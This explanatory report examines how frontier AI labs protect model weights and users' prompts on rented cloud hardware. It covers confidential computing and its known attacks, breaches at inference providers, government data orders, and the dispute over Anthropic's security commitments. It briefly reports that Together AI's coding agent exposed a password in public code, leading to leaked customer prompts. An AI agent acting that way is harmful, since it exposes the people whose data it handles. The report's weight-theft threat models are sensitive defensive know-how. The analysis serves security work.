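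| Host or hypervisor engineer | Stopped on current chips with no known software flaw | Can't read the memory, but may recover prompts through side channels |
| Technician | Slowed, and usually stopped | Can fit an interposer but also needs control of the host |
| Technician and host engineer together | Slowed | Have all the access that the published attacks need |
| Executive who can direct both | Slowed | Has to involve other people, who may refuse or report it |

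If the provider runs the KMS instead, confidential computing doesn't stop its key administrators at all.

It is less clear whether the protection holds against someone who writes the provider's firmware. The review by Ritual's employee describes BadAML, an attack in which the host gives a virtual machine configuration tables that contain code. The virtual machine's operating system runs the code, which can read the virtual machine's private memory. The attestation would reveal this only if it covered the tables, and the review found that Google's published reference values didn't cover them. A lab should therefore ask its provider exactly which parts of the startup process the attestations cover.

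Governments may have more options than any employee. Sakurai notes that the chip maker knows either a processor's attestation key or the secret used to derive it. A government with legal power over both the chip maker and the cloud provider might be able to obtain that key from one and the encrypted weights from the other, without fitting an interposer. Nobody has shown that a government has done this.

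The protection may barely slow the technician and the engineer if they work together. Their equipment costs at most a few hundred dollars more than a day's rent for a server with eight accelerators, and the attack itself takes minutes. Their main obstacles are recruiting each other, opening a server and leaving no trace. A lab can make tampering harder to hide by withdrawing a server's approval in the KMS whenever the machine shuts down unexpectedly or goes in for repair, and restoring it only after someone the lab trusts has looked inside.

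## How does the risk to customers' data differ from the risk to weights?

A technician and a host engineer who got into a running server's memory would find users' prompts there as well as the model, and the prompts would be much easier to steal. A thief who takes five percent of a model's weights can't run the model, but customers' data consists of a huge number of separate pieces of information that are each worth something alone, and more arrive every second.

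Egress limits therefore give customers little protection. Even under RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, which would make stealing a terabyte take centuries, an attacker could steal 80 five-kilobyte replies an hour, or about 700,000 a year. An AWS access key is only 60 characters long, so more than 6,000 would fit within the same hourly limit.

A stolen model loses much of its value once better ones are available, whereas a medical history in a customer's data can stay sensitive for life. But a lab can protect old conversations by deleting them, while it has to keep the weights of any model it still offers.

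There are also far more confirmed thefts of customers' data than of weights, partly because breach-notification laws make companies report data thefts. The difference is therefore weaker evidence of what thieves prefer than it seems.

### One prompt on two routes

Suppose a hospital administrator pastes a patient's letter into an AI assistant and asks for a summary. The hospital might buy the assistant from a lab that runs it on rented machines, or use the same model through Amazon's Bedrock platform.

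If the hospital buys from the lab, the letter first reaches the lab's gateway, the servers that check who sent each request and pass it on. Encryption protects the letter until it reaches the gateway, or only until it reaches an outside network company if the lab uses one to handle incoming traffic. The gateway passes the letter to the model and often to programs that check for misuse. Labs keep some of the data those programs process. In 2025 OpenAI's default for developers was to keep abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and Anthropic could keep exchanges that its systems had flagged for up to two years.

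The model then processes the letter on the cloud provider's server, where a host engineer may be able to read it unless the lab uses confidential computing. The serving software may save intermediate results to avoid repeating work when the customer asks a follow-up question. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a private service must protect these caches, along with anything the model retrieves from storage or outside sources. If the assistant keeps a history, the conversation also goes into a database and its backups.

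On Bedrock, AWS does nearly all of this itself, and the lab never sees the letter.

| Step | Lab's own service on rented machines | Same model on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Lab, and perhaps a network company; lab's terms with the hospital | AWS; its terms with the hospital |
| Misuse checks | Lab's systems and reviewers; lab's usage and retention policies | AWS's systems, and its reviewers for some models; AWS's terms |
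| Processing | Lab, and possibly the provider's host engineers; lab's contract with the provider | AWS, within the limits it sets on its own operators; AWS's terms |
| History, logs and backups | Lab, and the provider if it holds the keys; both contracts | Hospital, if it keeps them, and AWS if it holds the keys; AWS's terms |

On the first route, the provider owes its duties to the lab, under a contract that the hospital will probably never read. With Bedrock, one fewer company can see the letter, but AWS then holds a copy of the model, so the arrangement that better protects the customer's data may put the weights at greater risk. Some platforms sell a lab's model but forward requests to the lab's own servers, so a buyer has to ask who runs the model.

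Customer information also spreads beyond the main route. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, a company that analysed visits to OpenAI's developer website, and exported details that identified some of the site's users. OpenAI said the attacker got no chats, API requests or passwords, but such details can still help someone trick users into revealing their passwords.

### Promises not to keep data

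Many business customers ask for *zero data retention*. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, this means that a company doesn't routinely store prompts and responses after it has processed a request. How much that helps depends on how long an intruder stays. If a service receives $r$ requests a day and keeps them for $T$ days, an intruder who can read everything for $D$ days gets

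$$r \times (T + D) \text{ requests}$$

If a service receives a million requests a day, an intruder who stays for two days gets 32 million requests if the service keeps data for 30 days, and 2 million if it keeps none. An intruder who stays for 120 days gets 150 million or 120 million, so by then a promise to keep no data reduces the loss by only a fifth.

In November 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported the results of the test with fake secrets that led OpenRouter to disconnect three companies. Moore's team at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including AWS keys to empty accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). If someone used a key, the team knew which prompt that person had read.

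The team found that attackers had been stealing prompts from three hosting companies, beginning in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and within hours they tried some of the keys in those requests. Real customers' requests went through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly took those too. Moore said that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside the system.

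Other leaks required no break-in. Some services buy capacity on marketplaces where the cheapest seller handles the request. The Chinese edition of the anoni.net summary, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), says sellers there could turn on logging and keep customers' prompts. The sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the test servers named in the prompts. Every company that forwards a request can see the full prompt and reply.

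The test also found that a Chinese lab's systems extracted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of the requests that carried an instruction not to collect or retain data. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, described similar behaviour in a notice on 24 November, saying its security monitoring had saved links from some forwarded requests, including ones marked for zero retention, and had automatically visited some of those links. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it identified and deleted the links. It found no disclosure of prompts or replies to outsiders beyond those visits. But a private link can let anyone who has it open a document, so saving the link alone may be enough to expose what the customer wanted to hide.

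*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), a first-hand statement from OpenRouter, the intermediary, reports that it disconnected three companies and withdrew the zero-data-retention (ZDR) label from 125 endpoints, the entry points that companies offer for particular models. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, summarise the affair as "a bunch of providers aren't actually doing ZDR". This slightly overstates the evidence, because OpenRouter withdrew some of the labels as a precaution. OpenRouter now wants assurances and validation before it restores any labels, and it is adapting Dragos's method to run its own regular checks.

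One of the notices that OpenRouter links to comes from Together AI, which serves open models. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had saved samples of customers' prompts for software testing. An AI coding agent then put a password for that collection into public code, and an intruder downloaded the samples, including five of the researchers' decoys. Most of the requests dated from four days in June and July. Together AI says it was authorised to collect them, so the case illustrates how prompts can end up in places that customers don't think to ask about.

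Dragos's method can prove a leak but can't show that a service is safe, because a thief who copies a prompt and never uses the key leaves no trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the companies whose notices OpenRouter lists. The test found some large American providers fetching links again after a request, which might have been a security scan. A frontier lab's customers have better reason to trust its promise than a stranger's on a marketplace, but they can't inspect either company's systems. Customers can at least plant their own decoys, a check that has no easy equivalent for weights.

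### The breach at Fireworks

Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that intruders were using its internal credentials. Its first notice, on 9 October, reported no sign that account or model data had leaked. A later bulletin, summarised in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), reported that the intruders had reached secrets that a few customers had stored for evaluation jobs.

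The second intrusion began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. The next day, according to the Fireworks notice that Greig quotes, they used that provider to reach the machines and "run an unauthorized workload". They took billing records, a few customers' secrets, parts of datasets and some unfinished model weights, which belonged to Fireworks's customers. The case is a public example of weights being stolen through a rented machine, though nobody has said that any of them came from a frontier lab.

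Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) dates the general notice to customers to 9 November. Three well-known companies traced losses of their own to Fireworks:

- **Uber** had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reports that an attacker with Fireworks's valid credentials read drivers' licence data there without setting off Uber's alerts. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) counts at least 7,870 people in notices to three US states.
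- **Cursor**, which makes a coding assistant, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. The records contained passwords that nobody had blacked out. According to David, these led to a tampered version of a Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.
- **Notion**, which makes workplace software, lost transcripts of chats with its AI assistant.

According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that the intruders had taken a small amount of artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted its data there on 4 November, 11 days after the intrusion. On 6 November Fireworks said that customers' data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed what the intruders had taken. Fewer than one percent of Notion's workspaces were affected. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who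 wrote them, but Notion advised affected customers to replace any password they had pasted into a chat.

Fireworks also says that zero retention is on by default for its model-serving business and that it has found no evidence of leaked prompts or replies from that traffic. Notion's account can also be true, because Notion had separately sent chats to Fireworks to sort into categories, for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Fireworks therefore held the same kind of text as a stored dataset, which its promise about live requests didn't cover.

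The thieves may not have wanted the transcripts, since Fireworks attributes the attack to a group engaged in "LLMjacking", or stealing access to AI models and reselling it. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues link the growing interest in such companies to Anthropic's efforts to stop distillation, which would make other routes to its models more valuable. A customer's data can therefore be at risk because its supplier holds something else that thieves want.

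### Letting users check for themselves

Apple's Private Cloud Compute replaces part of the retention promise with a check that a phone can run. Apple publishes the software that runs on its servers and records each version's fingerprint in a public log that nobody can change undetected. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server's attestation matches an entry in the log. It then encrypts the request for servers that pass this check, so Apple's own gateway can't read it. The server deletes the request after replying, and Apple's staff can't log in to view it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address.

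Users don't check the software themselves. Outside researchers inspect the published software, and the phone connects only to servers running it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* observes that companies are fairly often suspected of running a different program from the one they claim to run, a problem attestation is meant to address. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that without a way to check the program, a customer has to trust the model's owner even if the hardware blocks the cloud provider's access.

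NEAR AI sells a similar service to businesses and says the browser company Brave verifies the service for users of its assistant, Leo. In November 2026 an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that NEAR AI uses to run models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 agents that ran outside its TEEs. It adds that on 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests on one server, "including requests running in confidential mode".

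That admission doesn't mean that anyone broke the hardware. The program that runs a model has to see the prompt, so anyone who takes over that program can read it too, even if the program's attestation is valid. A careful reader of the code might have found the flaw, but nobody stopped it from reaching production. OpenAI's Private Inference will face the same problem.

Private inference also conflicts with monitoring for misuse, because a lab that can't read prompts can't have a person review suspicious ones. The lab can run an automatic check inside the TEE and release only the result, but it then has to decide how to respond to flagged prompts that nobody can investigate.

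### When a government asks

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. Officials still need legal process, normally a judge's warrant for the contents of messages. A European hospital that uses a US provider therefore can't avoid such an order by choosing servers in Frankfurt. The Act lets a provider object when an order about a foreign customer would break another country's law, but only if that country has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do.

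Investigators seeking the letter in the example could go to the lab or its cloud provider. US Justice Department guidance from 2017 told prosecutors to approach the business using the cloud before the provider, where practical. If the provider holds a usable key, it can produce the readable letter, perhaps under an order not to tell the lab. If only the lab has the key, the provider can produce just an encrypted file, and investigators need the lab's help to read it. The lab then learns of the request and can contest it, though it may still have to comply. The hospital may hear nothing unless it holds the key itself.

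The Justice Department describes the CLOUD Act as "encryption neutral", meaning that it creates no new power to make a company decrypt data. Other laws may still require decryption. Holding the encryption key elsewhere doesn't protect a prompt that the provider can read in memory.

Data is safest from such orders if it is deleted before the order arrives. In May 2025 a US court told OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, for a copyright case brought by the New York Times. The order didn't affect developers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

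A government could instead demand that a company change its software to record future requests. With Apple's design, the company would have to list the altered software in the public log, or phones would not use it. That makes a secret change difficult, but a government can also press a company to withdraw the protection openly. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest encryption for stored data after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access.

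## Do labs' security commitments cover theft by their cloud providers?

If a technician and a host engineer can together get past confidential computing, so can an executive with authority over both. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand this kind of theft but probably couldn't. Two people at Anthropic replied, and much of the argument depended on whether a cloud provider's staff count as a lab's "insiders".

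### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary commitment that ties the company's safeguards to how much harm its models could do. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, included a security standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for models that might, for example, help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. For such a model, Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". If it couldn't, it promised to restrict deployment and further scaling.

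The policy listed which attackers the standard covered.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist organisations | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks on unknown flaws |
| Internal employees who pose a "basic insider risk" | "Sophisticated" insiders and those working for a state |
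| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | |

A footnote defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, regardless of skill. Even a skilled hacker on staff counted as a basic insider without such access.

Anthropic had widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, in what it called a minor revision. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It first put the standard into effect that month, when it released Claude Opus 4.

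Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, gives the reasons for the change. Anthropic thought the main danger at this level was that large numbers of people might use a model without its safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. This reasoning seems incomplete, because a single thief who posted the weights online would give everyone a copy without safeguards.

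### Habryka's argument

Habryka reasoned as follows:

1. **The policy covers corporate espionage teams.** It makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. **The weights are in those companies' ordinary data centres.** He inferred this from the many regions in which the three companies offered Claude, Anthropic's model.
3. **A senior executive could arrange physical access.** Anthropic probably had no cameras in the buildings and no tamper-proof record of who reached its machines. Even if it had, it could hardly check whether the provider was lying about where the servers were.
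4. **A skilled team with that access could extract the weights.** Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs had recently described what would make this much harder, and most of those measures weren't standard practice in data centres.
5. **Anthropic was therefore probably not meeting its commitment.**

The second step is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The weights must be in some of the provider's data centres, but listing a region on the price list doesn't prove they are in that region, since the provider may forward requests elsewhere. Researchers published attacks through memory slots that autumn. These make the fourth step more plausible, although nobody has demonstrated one on a server running a frontier model.

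The first step is more open to challenge than Habryka allowed, because of the exclusion for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. He considered and rejected this exclusion, writing that the theft wouldn't need a state's backing or an unknown flaw, and that if Amazon and Google counted, far more than ten organisations would qualify.

But the wording depends on what a group is capable of, not on the method it uses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the richest companies in the world and employ some of its best security researchers. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also fits them, since it left out groups that the model wouldn't make meaningfully more capable of harm. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky, the two Anthropic staff who replied, made this argument. Under this reading, the commitment would still cover theft by most smaller neoclouds, which clearly wouldn't rank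 among the ten best-resourced attackers.

Habryka also worried about Microsoft, which had just agreed to host Claude. He understood its data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so a wider range of attackers might be able to get in, but he said he was "really not confident of this".

Habryka also said that hosting the weights this way wasn't especially reckless, and he wasn't sure whether strong security at Anthropic would be good for the world. Another participant suggested that weak security might slow the race between labs, because a company would hesitate to spend $100 billion on a model that competitors could steal. Habryka objected only because he thought a written commitment should mean something and that Anthropic had made one it couldn't keep.

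### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, "and cloud environments are no different". He said it had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, and agreed that it would have been in violation if it had. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners.

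Habryka then asked whether Anthropic was confident that none of its providers could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. Habryka says Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 change had addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders, and added some comments off the record.

One of Clinton's answers concerns which protections Anthropic has in place, and the other concerns which attackers they are meant to stop. Both can be true, because a lab can use the same protections in every data center without any of them stopping the cloud provider that owns it. The policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, but not to publish the document, so outsiders can't check it.

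Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of the policy, also replied that the May change put this threat out of scope. He doubted it was realistic. He didn't think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft "at least until/unless AI capabilities are far beyond today's". With then-current models, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups. He thought security that stopped most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that threat, and that theft by a provider didn't add much to it.

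Others in the discussion defended the providers. One cited AWS's Nitro System and NCC Group's favourable review of it. That review excluded physical security, so it offers little evidence about whether Nitro would stop a team with physical access to the server. Habryka guessed that a "mildly sophisticated" team with unlimited access to a typical rack running Claude could get the weights. He had no test to support this, and Anthropic hasn't published one that refutes it.

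### Who counts as an insider?

Karnofsky argued that the word "insider" naturally includes a cloud provider's staff. He cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and reasoned that people with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons, whoever employs them. He added that the company has its own reasons to keep this group small and vetted.

Habryka took "insider" to mean an employee of Anthropic, or at most a contractor. If the word included everyone with access to the machines, he wrote, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of competing companies and still comply with its policy. He estimated that under Karnofsky's definition the policy excluded 2,000 to 3,000 potential thieves, while he and other readers had expected it to exclude 50 to 100.

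Karnofsky then clarified that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves. He had asked around but still wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to the systems that process the weights. He considered a partner's employees in scope if they could physically reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said the judgement wasn't his to make and he didn't know all the details.

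This changed the disagreement considerably, because it brought technicians and probably most executives at the provider back under the policy.

| Who is a "sophisticated insider"? | Provider's technician or executive | What Anthropic's promise requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own people with access to the machines (Habryka) | Covered, as part of a corporate espionage team | Strong protection against the provider |
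| Anyone with access to the machines, whoever employs them | Not covered | No protection against these people |
| Anyone authorised to access the weights (Karnofsky's clarification) | Covered, unless authorised | Strong protection against people who can reach the machines without permission to see the weights |

On the third reading, whether Anthropic was keeping its promise depends on whether its defences work, which Habryka had doubted from the start. He pointed this out, and the two did not reach agreement.

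The text of the policy mostly supports Habryka's definition. The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", the changelog refers to "employees", and a separate clause covers partners' environments. Habryka was 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would side with him. He had consulted between five and fifteen people and several language models. The models' answers matched his view, but they are weak evidence because they were based only on the same ambiguous text.

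Karnofsky has a better case on ordinary usage, since security specialists often count contractors and suppliers as insiders. But a reader shouldn't need an outside definition to learn whether a promise covers theft by the company that owns the server. Habryka suggested, in order of preference, an explicit exception for major cloud providers, a different word for the excluded group, or a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification or revision in the next version.

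### Is a lab only as secure as its provider?

Someone who breaches a compute provider can't read stored files that only the lab can decrypt, and confidential computing can also block some attacks on a running model. In these cases, Habryka's summary of his case, that a lab's model weight security is "at most as good as its compute providers' security", is wrong if taken literally.

The claim is much stronger for a model running on an ordinary server, where the lab depends on the provider to control both access to the machine and the software that the lab's own software runs on.

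Amazon and Google are probably better at keeping outsiders out of a data centre than most labs would be, but that doesn't help if one of their own executives orders a server opened. A security certification or a good record against hackers is evidence only that a provider can keep outsiders out.

For a lab that uses several providers, the claim is actually too generous, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose, hypothetically, that the yearly chance of a successful theft is 1 percent at each of two providers and 3 percent at a third. If the three risks are independent, the chance of losing the model somewhere is

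$$1 - (0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.97) \approx 4.9\%$$

The lab is then less secure than it would be with its weakest provider alone. Adding a fourth provider would raise the risk further, however secure that provider was. A lab can limit the increase by running its most sensitive models at fewer sites, but that leaves less capacity to serve them.

### Would a provider want to steal a model?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, so each has something to gain from stealing a rival's. But Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. A theft could reduce the value of those investments and drive away customers who trust the same company with their own secrets.

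For the company as a whole, theft makes sense only if the copy is worth more than the expected cost of getting caught. With $G$ for the gain, $c$ for the chance of discovery and $L$ for the loss if that happens, the condition is

$$G > c \times L$$

If a provider had a one in five chance of being caught stealing a model and would then lose $50 billion in business and investments, the copy would have to be worth more than $10 billion to justify the theft. These figures are invented, but they show why a large provider could decide against stealing a model even if it thought it probably wouldn't be caught.

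A cloud provider would also gain less from stealing Anthropic's Claude than it might seem, because it couldn't openly sell the stolen model and can already pay to use Claude. It would mostly gain the ability to study the model's design, remove its safeguards, or train its own models on Claude's outputs without Anthropic noticing.

On a platform such as Bedrock, the provider already operates a copy of the model, so it might be able to misuse the model without a break-in, by running computation that the contract forbids. This would probably be harder to discover than the crime Habryka described.

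Habryka didn't think theft by a provider was particularly likely either. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's emissions-test cheating scandal, which he called "a really big deal, but not unprecedented". Volkswagen's case shows that people at a company may cheat even when the company has a great deal to lose.

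An executive's interests can differ from the cloud provider's. An executive whose career depends on a struggling AI project could gain a lot from stealing a competitor's methods, while shareholders would bear most of the losses if the theft were discovered. The executive would still need help from several employees, any of whom might report the theft. A smaller provider has less business to lose and may own no part of the lab, but it is less likely to have an AI project that could use the weights.

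These incentives can change. If the chance of an attempt stayed at 6 percent a year, the chance of at least one attempt over five years would be about 27 percent.

Karnofsky's doubt also depended on AI not yet being far more capable. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could automate, or at least dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. A copy of such a system would be worth far more to a rival than Claude was in 2025. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also notes that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company makes it harder to copy a model's abilities through ordinary use.

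### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic replaced the disputed policy on 24 February 2026. The rewrite removed the list of attackers and the footnote about insiders, wording that Karnofsky had wanted clarified or revised. In the newest version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, they appear only in the old changelog entry.

Anthropic still promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, but readers now have to look in other documents to find what those protections are meant to stop. According to the security blogger's summary, the risk report published in August gives a scope much like the old one. It covers corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders or states using new attacks. The disagreement over who counts as an insider therefore applies to the new policy too.

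Failing to meet the standard now has weaker consequences, however. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further scaling if it failed. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that the rewrite dropped the implied commitment to pause. It also changed protection at RAND's SL4, which is meant to withstand leading state hacking groups, from an Anthropic commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. They add that Anthropic didn't lower its existing protections and that the old commitment already had an escape clause.

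In one of its new recommendations, Anthropic advises labs to defend the weights of models that can automate research against the strongest plausible attackers, except those bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. This exception could cover cloud providers that also develop AI. If Google joined such a regime, Anthropic could follow its own advice without planning for theft by Google, although it would presumably still have to plan for theft by an individual Google employee.

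The same recommendations call for limits on malicious employees and other insiders with the highest levels of access. They mention contractors and the lab's chief executive, but not the cloud provider's staff.

Outside checks are limited. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its security works. Anthropic must have a risk report reviewed externally in only two cases: when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information that matters to the assessment, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for a review. The August report lists ten security controls and withholds the caveats to six, without identifying which six. Withholding them is reasonable when they could help a thief, but customers can't tell how many concern the cloud provider.

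Anthropic also has security goals that go further than its commitments. In October 2026 it added data-centre physical security and platform security to a list of improvements, saying both matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal servers. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of the list by 1 July 2027. It says it may change these goals, and it doesn't publish the full details.

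Anthropic has been slower to adopt confidential computing, the protection most relevant to a dishonest provider. Its *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 the company considered studying whether it could use the technique throughout a model's development. By April it had chosen two other projects, one of which was a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, including isolated networks. In October, Anthropic reported that it hadn't concentrated on physical security in that work but planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

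The provider also has contractual duties. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must keep a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. These terms can make a provider liable for lax security. They protect less well against theft ordered by the provider's leadership, since a company willing to steal a model would also break a contract.

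The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting legal requirements such as SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The framework also covers the protection of model weights, so a lab's legal duties may differ from the promises that Habryka and Karnofsky argued about.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach a "High" level of capability. It describes that security mainly by types of control, such as restricted access, monitoring and independent audits. A customer can't tell from such a list whether OpenAI expects its controls to stop a stranger on the internet, a technician at the host, or the host's chief executive.

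The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead recommends security roughly in line with RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, so it wouldn't address a dishonest technician, no matter who employed them. At SL3, RAND requires suppliers to be as secure as the lab. That rule would apply to an outside host if Google DeepMind adopts RAND's detailed requirements along with the level.

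## Is a lab safer if it owns its hardware?

If a lab owned and ran all its data centres, the technicians would work for the lab rather than a provider, so they would clearly count as insiders. The labs closest to that position in late 2026 belong to larger companies. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which designs many of its own chips and servers, although some of these are in other companies' buildings. SpaceX trains its Grok models at its own site. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such parent company and mainly use machines that other companies own.

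### Who owns the sites

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of a planned share sale. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Between May and October it also signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. A newer programme, Anthropic Direct, is supposed to provide a growing share of its capacity. Forlini describes it as Anthropic setting up its own data centres.

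"Own" overstates Anthropic's position. Its partners find the land and power and still manage the buildings after they open. Anthropic leases the chips as well, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet. The first site under the programme opened this year.

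One of these partners is Fluidstack, a British company that is developing sites for Anthropic in Texas and New York. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called that project the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through cloud companies. In August 2026 Anthropic announced another venture, Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic. Funds managed by the asset manager Macquarie will own Theseus with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Anthropic will not own, build or fund the sites, according to Dina's *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (2026).

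Less is publicly known about the other labs. 22V Research (2026), which writes for investors, mentions in passing that OpenAI is pursuing similar strategies in Georgia and with the developer SB Energy. Dina reports that Meta has moved $279 billion of data-centre leases off its balance sheet, so even a company that could afford to buy data centres is leasing them.

The companies' stated reasons for these sites have little to do with security. Anthropic (2025) said the Fluidstack sites would focus on "maximizing efficiency for our workloads". In its press release, Macquarie (2026) gives growing demand for Claude as the reason for Theseus and doesn't mention protecting the models. According to Forlini, Anthropic says in its prospectus that Anthropic Direct should bring long-term savings and make the company less dependent on suppliers that compete with it. Anthropic also worries that these suppliers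 could "gain insight" into how its business runs, but that concern is about its plans and computing needs, not its model weights. On the public evidence, better security is a possible benefit of these sites rather than the reason for building them.

### Renting, leasing and owning compared

In the table, both kinds of provider rent bare metal to the lab. "Owned and operated" means the lab owns the building and servers, and its own employees run them.

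| | Large cloud provider | Neocloud | Leased dedicated site | Owned and operated site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's staff | On site if the provider develops AI | Usually absent | Absent, unless a rival runs the site | Absent |
| Lab's own staff | Few on site; many may have remote access | Same | Same, plus some to watch the operator | Everyone who runs the site |
| Builders and maintenance contractors | Provider chooses them | Provider or its landlord chooses them | Developer chooses them; lab can negotiate | Lab chooses them |
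| Chip and server makers | Outside makers, plus the provider's own designs | Outside makers | Outside makers | Outside makers |
| Other tenants | On the same site | On the same site, sometimes behind weak barriers | None | None |
| Custody of retired drives | Provider | Provider | Depends on the lease | Lab |
| Control of keys | Lab can hold them | Lab can hold them | Lab can hold them | Lab |
| Ability to inspect | Mostly the provider's own records | Whatever the lab can negotiate | Whatever the lease allows | Complete, if the lab has the skills |
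| Sites holding weights | Often many | Several | Few, but on top of the rented ones | Few, if the lab stops renting |

A lab that rents servers can still hold the encryption keys to its stored files. Owning a server changes who can get near it while a key is in its memory.

A lab that owns and operates its site doesn't share it with other tenants or a rival's staff. Anthropic, by contrast, rents capacity from SpaceX, a competitor. In the filing that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX says this capacity is spread across two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, and that it is training Grok 5 at the second. SpaceX's technicians may therefore be repairing both companies' servers in the same building. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, after which SpaceX gets the machines back with whatever is still on the drives. That is ample time for Anthropic to destroy its encryption keys,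 but doing so protects the data only if Anthropic encrypted everything from the start.

Ownership also stops a government from getting users' data through a provider without the lab's knowledge, since any order has to go to the lab.

### Risks that move to the lab

A lab that owns its hardware still needs people to do most of the jobs that expose a model. Somebody has to replace failed memory, update the firmware, administer the keys, read the security logs and dispose of old drives. If the lab employs these people, the risk comes from its own staff instead of the cloud provider's. Morgan Stanley lost its drives even though it owned the equipment and hired the disposal firm itself.

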